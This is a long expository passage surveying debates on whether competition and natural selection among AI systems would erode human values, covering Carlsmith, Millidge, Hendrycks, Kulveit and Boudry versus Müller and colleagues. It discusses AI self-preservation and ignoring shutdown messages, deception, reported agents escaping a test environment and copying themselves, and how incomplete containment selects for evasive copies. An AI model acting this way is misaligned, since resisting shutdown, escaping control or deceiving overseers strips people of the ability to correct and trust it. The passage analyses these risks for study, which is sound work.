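- Some competitions reward serving people. A coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers.
- People coordinate through governments, professional codes and friendships.

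Alexander expected technology to weaken all four. Minds that copy themselves would use up the spare resources, as Hanson and Bostrom had argued. Drugs might keep workers going without sleep, and a plantation with coffee-picking robots would no longer need to attract workers. Coordination would fail against any machine more powerful than everybody else combined. A well-run society could not escape competition by isolating itself, because its rivals would still have armies and cheaper goods. He therefore hoped for a superintelligent "Gardener" that would share human values and rule the universe, a form of Bostrom's singleton.

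Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply, argues that the essay is too pessimistic because it assumes people are entirely selfish, when making them even 5 per cent less selfish would change the outcome. This may explain why real societies avoid many such traps. But on the rats' island, selection removes any generosity that doesn't also help those who show it, so the reply works only if some generosity does.

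Present AI systems show some evidence of the mechanism. An October 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, discussed in the Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?*, studied language models that compete for audiences in settings such as advertising and election campaigns. The models showed harmful behaviour that nobody had asked for, which El and Zou called "emergent misalignment". The models were competing for an audience's approval over a short period, so this is only a distant analogue of selection over many generations.

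### Value erosion as a problem for AI governance

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, brought the worry to researchers who study how societies should manage AI. They already feared that companies or countries racing to build advanced AI would neglect safety to save time. Dafoe pointed out that the same pressure applies to any value that reduces competitive performance. His possible present-day examples of value erosion were the loss of privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. He thought that in the long run competition might spread companies, countries or autonomous AI systems that make bad values permanent.

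This kind of harm is hard to blame on anyone. Dafoe compared it to the effects of the combustion engine, which include urban sprawl, new forms of warfare and climate change. No single inventor or driver could have prevented them by being more careful. He called such dangers structural risks, to distinguish them from accidents and deliberate misuse. If value erosion is a structural risk, persuading one company to behave well will achieve little unless its competitors face the same limits. In a later interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that when one group adopts an advantage, all the others must adopt it too or lose their resources.

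### Labour and the values that direct it

In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith divided the problem into parts and thought some much easier than others. He used "goodness" to mean things such as pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering. He assumed that in the long run these things need at least some powerful agents who care about them.

Carlsmith thought humans would certainly be unable to compete as workers, because once AI is advanced enough, some machine will do almost any job better and for less. He noted that people who expect everyone to still want human priests and poets are assuming that humans will still have the money to pay them.

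Human values might survive this loss. Carlsmith distinguished labour, the values that direct the labour, and the things that those values concern. If a parent hires a guard to protect her children, the guard does the labour, the parent's love directs it, and the children are what she values. This arrangement can work even if the guard doesn't love the children and the children can't fight. AI systems might likewise do all the work while people decide what the work is for. An AI assistant could earn money and defend its owner, who would spend the proceeds on a pleasant life. Carlsmith found this picture strange and in many ways doubtful, but it shows that people whose labour is uncompetitive may still have competitive values.

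The plan works only if engineers can give AI systems the right goals, which is the problem of technical alignment. Goodness may be harder to specify than a simple target such as clicks on a website, which would put people who want good outcomes at a disadvantage. Carlsmith set this difficulty aside too, and asked whether good values would still lose if engineers could give an AI any goal equally easily.

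### Races that everyone would rather avoid

Some competition leaves all participants worse off than they could have been. In an arms race, two countries may each build a huge arsenal because the other has one, although both would prefer small arsenals and more money for other things. A wasteful race to colonize space can have the same structure. Carlsmith thought that *Meditations on Moloch* did not adequately distinguish such races from cases in which one side wants the race.

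The earlier model, in which two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one, shows how much an agreement could save. If both use up half of what they own in the race, each keeps a quarter of a galaxy and gets half of the new one, for a total of 0.75 galaxies. If they agree to split the new galaxy without a race, each ends up with a whole galaxy.

Everyone gains from such an agreement, so Carlsmith was fairly optimistic that future agents would find ways to make it binding, though he acknowledged that this is hard to do in practice. Assadi's examples illustrate the difficulty. Some states cannot prove their strength without revealing secrets, and some cannot trust a stronger neighbour to stop.

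### The strategy-stealing assumption

Agreements do not help if good values are themselves a handicap. The usual reason for thinking they are not is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy a competitor uses to gain power. The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory, where it can sometimes be proved that a player will do at least as well as an opponent by adopting the opponent's strategy.

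The argument is that people with good values can use the same strategies as an AI system with bad values. Suppose the AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and the people control the rest. The people could divide their share into 99 equal parts and use each one as the AI uses its own. Each part should do at least as well as the AI on average, so the people should end up with about 99 per cent of the future. Shulman's Eudaimonians follow the same reasoning when they race like the Locusts and wait until the end to build good lives.

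Carlsmith compared a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need energy, factories and defences, and they behave alike until they decide what to make with their resources. A power-maximizer wants only to grow, so it never reaches that step. Carlsmith imagined one that arrives in a new galaxy and burns most of it to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip-maker would both consider this a terrible waste, because they wanted to use the galaxy, but they would fall behind unless they also destroyed what they were competing for.

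They cannot easily bargain with the power-maximizer either. In the two-player model, a player who places no value on savings spends everything and wins 71 per cent of the new galaxy. The other player can end up with at most about 0.59 of a galaxy in total, whereas two cooperative players could each have a full one. An opponent who doesn't value savings has no reason to accept an offer to end the race and save resources. Carlsmith compared cooperating with such an agent to cooperating with a leopard.

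This conclusion depends on what the power-maximizer wants. One that wants to control as much as possible over the whole future would have a reason to accept some agreements, since resources it burns today can't be used to build ships later. Only an agent that values burning resources in itself, or that doesn't look ahead, would refuse every deal of this kind. Sandberg's calculations suggest that burning more of a galaxy soon adds very little speed.

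Carlsmith admitted that his example was slightly unfair, because he had chosen the rival with the greatest advantage out of all possible rivals. Good values only have to beat the competitors that actually appear. But he also saw a steady pressure toward power-maximizing. An agent that begins to value money, territory or weapons for their own sake may gain on agents that want them only as means, so half-formed power-maximizers could become more extreme over time.

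### Other handicaps of good values

Carlsmith listed several other ways in which the assumption might fail:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or break promises.
- The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which good agents want to avoid.
- They may have to protect fragile biological humans.
- They may use resources to keep their own values from drifting, while some rivals do not care what their successors want.
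- Other values may be easier to persuade people to adopt.
- Good agents may stop to reflect while less careful ones act.

People often respond to the point about tyranny by saying that liberal democracies have been very successful. Carlsmith called the last hundred years a small sample of possible political systems, and worried that more effective but less pleasant systems remain undiscovered.

Even agents who follow no moral rules and care only about results can be at a disadvantage. A reader of the debate illustrated this with a game in which A and B compete for control and value the outcomes differently.

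| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a dangerous button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

B will press if it gets the chance, because it expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing. A can foresee this, so it expects only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. Pressing first is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

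Both players have the same button, but A has more to lose from using it, because A would find B's victory fairly good. A coin toss would be worth 2.5 to A, but B has no reason to accept one because it can expect A to give up. The symmetry argument assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss. When both can lose, the side that would find a disaster worse can be at a disadvantage. Another reader pointed out that the same problem arises if a small group can threaten to destroy things that others value.

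### The dangers of suppressing competition

If power-maximizers cannot be outcompeted or bought off, the remaining option is to stop them from arising or growing. A government might ban anyone from creating agents with such values, or limit reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require a lot of this, although he found it frightening. He recalled Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him.

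He first questioned whether it would work. The authorities would have to foresee which values will prove dangerous and prevent the same competition among their own officials and institutions. They would also have to let people learn and change without letting harmful values in. Bostrom's proposals for a singleton face the same difficulty. A civilization that had limited its own growth might also lose to aliens that had not, if the two met. Carlsmith thought such a meeting unlikely because he guessed that life is extremely rare.

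Even if the controls worked, he doubted they would turn out as their supporters imagine. A government strong enough to prevent unwanted values could become totalitarian, or it could be incompetent and protect itself from anyone who might do better, as guilds and monopolies have often done. Experiment and discovery might stop. Whether to adopt controls therefore depends partly on how bad the world would be without them.

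Carlsmith thought that forecasters might have made a future of competing power-maximizers sound too bleak, and he came to regret calling them "locusts". They would be intelligent, perhaps conscious, and might need to cooperate with each other. Carlsmith doubted that this would amount to love or kindness, since agents who are nice only when it helps them have no reason to be nice to the weak. He also didn't expect efficiency to guarantee beauty, and gave missiles as an example of something he did not find very beautiful.

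He also questioned the assumption that such a world would be monotonous. New strategies might keep appearing, as they do in an ecosystem, and produce a great variety of ways of life. He suggested that people might feel about such a world much as they do about wild nature, which some admire and others consider full of suffering. But he thought a very bad result was plausible enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

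### Millidge's case for competition

In December 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued at a workshop in San Diego that competition might preserve much of what people value. Alexander had feared that AI systems in Malthusian conditions would lose every value except reproduction. Millidge replied that humans and their values had evolved under Malthusian competition, so the theory that such competition destroys all values must be flawed.

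He began with plankton, which compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. An organism that uses energy for one ability has less for another, so specialists can survive alongside each other. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it. As a result, a strategy that does well while rare may do worse as it becomes common, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

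A standard model of animal conflict, here with invented numbers, shows how it can preserve variety. Animals meet in pairs over food worth 2 points. Two timid animals share it, and a timid animal leaves all of it to an aggressive one. Two aggressive animals fight, and the loser suffers an injury that costs 10 points. An aggressive newcomer does very well in a timid population, but its descendants increasingly meet each other. When they reach 20 per cent of the population, both types average 0.8 points per meeting:

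aggressive: 0.2 × (2 − 10)/2 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8
timid: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Neither type then has an advantage, so both persist. But the average score is lower than the 1 point each animal would get if all were timid, so selection can preserve variety and still make everyone worse off. If an injury took away fewer points than the food added, the aggressive type would take over completely. Uploads who accept deletion as calmly as those Shulman described might lose very little in a fight, which makes the comparison with animals less reassuring.

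Millidge argued more broadly that competition rewards cooperation. A group whose members trust one another can defeat people who fight alone. Affection and friendship hold such groups together, and anger leads members to punish those who take advantage of the group. Curiosity and play encourage animals to explore. He noted that other mammals seem to have many of these drives, and suggested that human societies turned them into more abstract ideas such as justice and duty. He thought liberalism spread partly because it let people with different beliefs work together.

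He also valued freedom from competition less than Alexander did. Without selection, he argued, traits drift at random, mostly toward states that people don't value. Hanson later raised a similar worry about cultural drift.

### When cooperation pays

Millidge said that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions:

- Many agents have roughly equal power, so that a group can restrain any one of them.
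- Agents can gain by working together.
- They deal with each other repeatedly.
- They remember past behaviour and learn about each other's reputations.
- They can communicate well.
- They have limited computing power, so a rule such as "do not steal" is more practical than calculating the results of every possible theft.

A simple example shows why repeated dealings matter. Suppose two partners each gain 3 points from a deal if both are honest and 1 point if both cheat. Someone who cheats an honest partner gains 5 points once, but from then on both always cheat. If w is the chance that they meet again after each deal, honesty pays when

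3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which means w ≥ 1/2.

If they will probably meet again, even a selfish agent does better by being honest. If they probably won't, cheating pays.

Millidge was unsure that AI systems would meet his conditions. One system might become much more powerful than the rest. Long-lived systems that each have only one goal might have little to trade. If AI systems could read each other's thoughts, they might cooperate perfectly without needing trust. With enough computing power, they could work out exactly when betraying others would benefit them, and would not need general rules of conduct. He accepted that a civilization of this kind might cooperate very well without having values in the usual sense.

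He also gave reasons to expect AI systems to cooperate more than humans do. They could remember past dealings perfectly and share their internal states directly. An Egyptian pharaoh who wanted to conquer distant land had to send a general who might turn against him, but an AI could send a copy of itself. Groups of AI systems might therefore merge into much larger minds, and eventually into a singleton. Millidge hoped that minds would join such a group only if it offered values they could share. A reader replied that minds with different values could bargain. A mind that wanted staples and had 1 per cent of the bargaining power could merge with one that wanted paperclips, and the merged mind would care 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples.

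His main practical suggestion for people today was to give human values to as many AI systems as possible, even if developers chose somewhat different ones. A large majority of decent systems could then unite against a few bad ones. This contradicts the usual fear that one badly designed system is enough to ruin everything, but it holds only if the bad systems remain weaker than the coalition.

### Cooperation without friendship

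Several readers accepted that AI systems might trade and keep agreements but doubted that this would preserve what people care about. One compared them to companies, whose reputations and contracts are useful to people, but said that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another pointed to how humans treat other animals, arguing that human kindness evolved mainly among beings of similar power and that advanced AI systems may have as much power over humans as humans have over animals.

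A further objection was that Millidge's argument shows only that competition can reward helpful behaviour. An intelligent agent could help others because it calculated that doing so benefited itself, without caring about them, and it would stop when the benefits stopped. Humans perhaps evolved affection because early humans could not calculate such benefits well enough. The objection is strongest for the most capable minds, which are also the most likely to win an intense competition.

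Some readers thought that no natural process, competitive or not, can be relied on to produce good things. Millidge largely agreed. He said that competition had produced goodness in humans and might do so again, but that future cooperation might not include humans or rest on values people would recognize as good.

### Institutions that no longer need people

During the discussion of Carlsmith's talk, someone suggested that markets make competition serve people, because companies must offer what customers want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever has money. His separation of labour from values assumes people can stop working and still have enough money and influence to direct the systems that replace them.

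Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave reasons to doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that economies, states and cultures serve human interests today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on human work and thought. About 60 per cent of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns a wage herself.

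If AI does the work more cheaply, wages stop providing most people with money to spend. Strikes lose their force because employers can replace the strikers. A government that gets its tax revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them. Oppressive states in the past still needed soldiers and workers, and could collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues warned that this limit on oppression might disappear.

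This scenario can happen without any AI system planning a takeover or wanting power for itself. A company that insists on human supervision makes slower decisions and loses business to one that does not. Students stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves fewer people able to do those jobs. The effects also reinforce each other across institutions. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

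Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. If human income doubled while the whole economy grew a hundredfold, the human share would fall from nearly all of it to about 2 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. These two degrees resemble the two ways in which Bostrom's eudaemonic agents could lose to fitter rivals, but here the losers are ordinary humans, and the loss could begin long before anyone settles space.

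Kulveit and colleagues argued that solving technical alignment would not be enough to prevent this. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, the owners might still have to ask for whatever kept them in business. Carlsmith thought the concern was best understood as a competitive disadvantage that remains after engineers have learned to give AI systems the right goals.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that scenarios like this one leave out political conflict. They describe many processes that make the problem worse but none that counteract it, as though people would lose their influence without organizing to keep it. He pointed out that people have often refused an invention or shaped how others used it. He also argued that expectations can change events, as when customers who believe a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their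 money. Fear of advanced AI might therefore cause major upheaval before the technology arrives.

This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or certain, but whether resistance would succeed is less clear. Kulveit and colleagues had argued that the institutions people would need to notice the decline and coordinate against it might already be under the influence of companies that profit from AI. A country that protected its workers would still have to compete with countries that did not, so either opposition would have to spread widely or the country would need some other way to keep its rivals from overtaking it.

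### The facts in dispute between Carlsmith and Millidge

Carlsmith expects humans to lose their place as workers, whereas Millidge hopes direct connections between brains and computers will let humans take part in an economy of AI systems. Neither thinks competition reliably produces good things, but they disagree about what kinds of agents it favours. Carlsmith's main worry depends on power-maximizers having a lasting advantage over agents who want to use what they gain. Millidge expects trade-offs and counter-strategies to preserve many types of agents. Carlsmith himself noted that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so there may be no single most competitive type. But variety alone would not protect human values, because all the surviving types might lack them.

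They also differ on how closely the things people value are tied to competitive success. If advanced minds need something like affection or a sense of fairness in order to cooperate, competition will tend to preserve it, but it may not if they can get the same benefits by calculation. Experience with humans and other animals cannot settle this, because none of them can calculate as well as these minds could, copy themselves or inspect each other's thoughts.

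Finally, much depends on how evenly power will be distributed. Millidge's coalitions can restrain a power-maximizer only while its rivals, acting together, are stronger. The restrictions that Carlsmith reluctantly favours would also have to take effect before a power-maximizer became stronger than everyone else.

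## 2023 to 2026: applying natural selection to competing AI systems

Carlsmith and Millidge asked which values would win if advanced AI systems competed. A narrower dispute began in 2023, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would shape the AI systems that companies build and make those systems selfish. Philosophers and biologists have debated this since, but they focus mainly on whether people would lose control of AI and say little about consciousness or play.

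### Two routes to an AI that protects itself

An AI system could come to resist shutdown through reasoning or through selection. The argument from reasoning goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and gather resources. Boudry and Friederich quote his prediction that AIs will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly build them otherwise. The AI researcher Stuart Russell summarized the argument by saying that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. The argument applies even to a single system, provided it has a goal and can foresee that shutdown would interfere with that goal.

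Natural selection requires a population, inherited differences and repeated copying, but no goals or foresight. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, and ten of them have a fault that makes them miss shutdown messages. Every evening an operator tells a random fifth of the agents to shut down, and every morning she fills the gaps with copies of agents that are still running. The ratio of faulty to normal agents grows by a quarter each day. About half the agents have the fault after three weeks, and about 99 per cent have it after six, even though no agent wants to survive and the operator never wanted agents that ignore her.

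The difference affects what counts as evidence and which remedies would work. If one model copies itself to another server to avoid deletion, this may result from its reasoning, but no selection has taken place. To address such reasoning, developers need to change a system's goals or how it plans, while addressing selection requires changing which systems people keep and copy.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls the argument from reasoning weak and speculative. He takes selection more seriously because it is known to have produced selfish and aggressive creatures and can act on software as well as living things. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that the word "goal" has two meanings. Animals have fixed drives and a deep impulse to preserve themselves, while programs have narrow targets that depend on context, and a language model does nothing until it receives a request.

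One of his readers answered that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period doubles roughly every seven months. This is a good reply, because Omohundro's argument from reasoning requires only a system that plans far enough ahead for its own shutdown to matter, not one with animal drives. The argument may therefore grow stronger as agents take on longer tasks, even if selection never starts.

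### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks set out the case for selection in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). He argued that AI development will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions:

- Many developers build AI systems, and users adapt them to different tasks with different goals and limits, so the systems vary.
- Some systems work better or cost less, so companies use more copies of them.
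- Developers carry the features of successful systems over into later ones, and companies with weaker designs imitate stronger ones.

He also pointed out that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change in a population, doesn't mention genes. In one common form it reads

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is a trait, such as how often an agent cheats, and w is the number of successors an agent leaves, including itself if it stays in use. The left side is the change in the population's average trait, multiplied by the average number of successors. The covariance term measures selection, and is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term covers every difference in the trait between an agent and its successors, such as those that arise when someone edits the copy or the agent learns something. In the example of the missed shutdown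 messages, the copies are exact, so the last term is zero and selection accounts for all of the change.

The conditions for natural selection do not determine which traits will spread, but Hendrycks expected business competition to favor selfish ones. Suppose one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, and a rival tells its own agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent has every option the first one has, plus some illegal ones. Even if it rarely uses those, it will do slightly better overall.

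Hendrycks also expected competition to erode human oversight, as Kulveit and colleagues later did. He imagined people checking an AI's work carefully at first, then stopping after months without needing to correct it. Later they would give it vague instructions, bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Once AIs began to design their successors, people would have less influence over each new generation. Hendrycks thought that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime; a billion in 80 years would mean a new one about every two and a half seconds.

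Like Dawkins, he defined selfishness by its effects and did not assume conscious intention. His examples of behaviour that is often selfish included an AI taking over a task and leaving a person jobless. This broad definition makes the prediction easier to defend but less alarming, since a pocket calculator that replaced a clerk might count too. A separate argument is needed to show that AIs would deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown.

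As part of that argument, Hendrycks thought that kinship and returned favours, which sustain altruism in nature, would probably not sustain it between people and AI systems that surpassed them in everything. Millidge's later hopes for cooperation rested mainly on what AI systems could offer one another, so he and Hendrycks could both be right.

In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) reduced the case to three steps: natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour, it may be a dominant force in AI development, and therefore future AI agents will have selfish tendencies. The conclusion is too definite, since the second step is only a possibility. The slides also describe self-preservation, deception and power-seeking as "instrumentally useful for information propagation". Unlike in Omohundro's similar argument, these traits are useful because they help the information spread, whether or not they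 help an agent reach any goal.

Hendrycks proposed three kinds of remedy: careful design of AI agents' motivations, limits on what they can do, and institutions that encourage cooperation. By his reasoning, the first two would not be enough if only some developers adopted them, because other developers' less altruistic systems would outcompete theirs. The institutions would have to persuade or force everyone to take part. This resembles Bostrom's argument that a single country could not protect eudaemonic agents for long.

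### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately copies reproduce the original, whether small changes in design lead to small changes in fitness, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck.

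AI systems differ in several ways from bacteria in a flask, which are close to the standard case of natural selection. Bacteria inherit most traits from a parent, whereas AI developers borrow freely from competitors, so lines of descent mix. Developers also replace whole designs at once, while selection usually works through many small steps. Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference to be that engineers have some idea in advance of what a change will do. They add that Hendrycks left it unclear whether new variants would come from copying errors or deliberate experiments.

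This shows that AI development fits the textbook picture of natural selection poorly, but it could still go wrong. Companies copying each other could spread a harmful trait faster than inheritance would. If one company found that a more manipulative assistant kept its customers longer, its rivals could adopt the idea within weeks.

Their argument about who does the selecting is stronger. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped and regained that control. House cats are in between, because most of them roam unsupervised. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so selection has favoured friendliness towards people. Some breeds, such as pit bulls, are aggressive towards other animals because breeders wanted them to be.

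On this view, developers, customers and regulators are domesticating AI. They favour obedient, helpful systems, to the point where Boudry finds today's models annoyingly cautious and too eager to please. Harsh competition doesn't change this as long as buyers want docile systems. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with other risky technologies, including aviation, where airlines compete hard but an aircraft that often crashed would lose its customers and its licence.

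They also deny that a "selfish" replicator must produce a selfish individual. Genes for fluffy fur spread among poodles because people like fluffy dogs. From the gene's-eye view, those genes are as selfish as any others, but they don't make poodles want to dominate anyone. Similarly, a training method that makes assistants polite may spread from company to company without making the assistants any less polite. Hendrycks could accept all of this, because his prediction depended on an environment that rewards selfish systems. The remaining dispute is whether the market for AI is such an environment.

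Boudry and Friederich concede that if superintelligent AIs reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive and eliminate their rivals, selection would favour the most dominant. Such systems would resist being reprogrammed or switched off, and would pose a grave danger to human societies.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that this danger may be close. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without anyone choosing the criteria. These scenarios correspond closely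 to domestication and ferality, respectively.

They think that the ability to evolve greater complexity may matter more than reaching human-level intelligence, and that evolving systems could be dangerous long before then, just as viruses cause great harm with no intelligence. In a statement published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller drew the lesson from biological evolution that evolving AI systems will be "particularly hard to control".

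Müller and colleagues gave several reasons why breeding AI might be less safe than breeding dogs. Much of the copying happens outside central control, because anyone can download an open-weight model or agent template, change it and pass it on. Hobbyists, customers and competitors therefore all influence what spreads. Rob Brooks wrote in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* that every new model adds to the variation on which selection can act.

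Selection also happens at several stages, and a later stage can undo an earlier one. A developer may choose docile systems, but a platform may then favour those that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour those that are good at attacking computers. Suppose a developer's tests reduce manipulative variants from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent of the systems it releases, but a platform's users then copy manipulative variants faster than the others, doubling the ratio between them each month. Manipulative variants would make up half the total after ten months, compared with a little over three months without the tests.

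Farmers breed cows for milk and dogs for coat colour, traits that don't affect who is in control. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, and people's advantage in that ability has allowed them to control animals. Boudry replied that programmers have spent decades making chess computers smarter without making them any harder to control, even though the computers now far outplay every grandmaster. An agent that manages a company's accounts is a better test of whether AI can become more capable without becoming harder to control, because it has to understand people and act outside a game, which a chess program never does.

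The fourth reason is that testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures, because, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry*, people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour. Suppose a system causes a disaster once in a million tasks. A developer who watches it perform 100,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need to watch about three million to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disaster. If customers then give copies of the system a billion tasks, they can expect about a thousand disasters.

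Boudry conceded that testing only behaviour carries some risk but noted that breeders had always worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and temperament for thousands of years while knowing nothing about genes. The comparison is reassuring about ordinary faults, since a bad dog can hurt only a few people before its owner notices, but less so about the rare and very large failures that Müller and colleagues had in mind.

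### Why incomplete containment favours evasion

If AI systems started reproducing on their own, people would presumably try to delete them. Müller and colleagues warned that this could backfire the way widespread antibiotic use can, by killing susceptible bacteria and leaving resistant ones to multiply. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that any control that is not completely effective will select for the ability to evade it.

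In the invented example below, ten million ordinary copies of a program are loose on the internet, along with ten copies of a variant that hides better. Both groups grow tenfold between clean-ups. Each clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the variant's.

| Clean-ups so far | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000,000 | 10 | 10,000,010 |
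| 2 | 100,000 | 250 | 100,250 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 6,250 | 7,250 |
| 6 | 10 | 156,250 | 156,260 |
| 9 | 0 | 19.5 million | 19.5 million |

The campaign looks very successful for the first four rounds, because the number of copies falls by more than 99.9 per cent. By the ninth round there are almost twice as many copies as at the start, and nearly all of them are hard to find.

The example also shows that containment doesn't have to be perfect. Each copy leaves ten, so a variant dies out if every clean-up deletes more than 90 per cent of its copies. At 95 per cent, the evasive copies would halve in number each round. Müller and colleagues are right that incomplete control always favours evasion, but evasive variants multiply only when deletion is slower than copying. This is still difficult for defenders, who have to stay above the threshold for every variant, including future ones.

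Boudry agreed that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate, noting that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. But he expected a long arms race without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. Parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, and people could use obedient AI systems to hunt the feral ones. He admitted that early humans broke this pattern by wiping out several species of large animals.

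The comparison with parasites is helpful as long as feral systems need people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies out, and a program that brought down the power grid would stop running. Systems that could run power stations and make their own chips would not have this limit, so the comparison fails in the case that worries Hendrycks most.

One of Boudry's readers suggested another reason for calm. Feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, so they still wag their tails and are friendlier than wolves. Escaped AI systems would likewise start with the docility their developers gave them. How long that docility lasted would depend on whether it slowed their copying. In the clean-up example, a useful trait took only a few rounds to spread from one copy in a million to most of the population.

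### Boudry's other replies

Boudry's answer also appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He argued that AI is further from a Darwinian scenario than Müller and colleagues suggest, and that selection by many different people does not amount to selection by nature. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and most dog breeds without a central plan, often without realizing what they were doing, and they produced great variety because they wanted different things. He thought that many owners with different wishes would similarly make it less likely that all AI systems became selfish.

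He answered the point about criminals and greedy platforms in the same way. Tobacco companies made cigarettes as addictive as they could, and he attributed that harm to human intentions. Whether a harmful system was bred or evolved by itself makes no difference to its victims, but it matters to governments. They can punish a company or change what it gains from selling the system, but they have no such power over a program that copies itself without an owner.

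The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues wrote that AI systems already deceive people and that this gives them leverage they could use to gain further abilities, including reproduction. Boudry called it an appearance of deception. He argued that a moth with false eyes on its wings knows nothing about them, but its genes spread if the trick works, whereas whether a language model is copied does not depend on whether it fools anyone. He added that developers respond to such behaviour by retraining their models, so deception has if anything reduced a model's chances of being copied.

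Boudry's distinction explains why deceptive answers are not evidence that selection has favoured deception. It gives less reason to think the answers are harmless, since a person can act on a false statement whatever produced it. Retraining removes only the deception that developers notice. If developers keep whichever version looks most honest, they may favour honest systems or systems whose dishonesty is harder to detect.

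Müller and colleagues also cited recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorized copies. They said these abilities did not evolve but could make an ecosystem scenario possible. A reader of Boudry described an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and kept moving their controls between public services over a weekend. The reader thought the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed. These cases show that escape and copying are feasible, but selection would also require the copies to keep reproducing, differ from one another and pass on those differences.

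Despite these disagreements, their practical recommendations overlap. Müller and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry replied that people who apply this principle often ignore the benefits lost by avoiding a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

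### Digital organisms and self-improving agents

The clearest case of ecosystem evolution in software is Tierra, which is much older than today's AI. The ecologist Thomas Ray built it as a virtual computer in which small programs copied themselves, sometimes with errors, and competed for memory and processing time. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selective pressure was for rapid self-replication. The programs became shorter because a short program takes less time to copy. Some then began to run other programs' copying instructions.

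*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that these parasites, which could not reproduce without other programs, led to hyper-parasites and to defences resembling immunity. It also describes a primitive form of sex, in which programs recombined their code, and cooperation among some programs. Ray had set the conditions but had not planned any of these outcomes. A program's fitness depended on what the other programs were doing.

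Tierra shows that selection can produce exploitation in software with no intelligence and no wish to exploit anyone. Tierra also produced cooperation, so it doesn't support a simple prediction of selfishness. But its programs had no job except to copy themselves, whereas an AI system that stops being useful loses the computing time its owner pays for. Tierra is therefore a guide to what might happen if AI systems could survive without being useful to an owner, but it gives little indication of how likely they are to reach that point.

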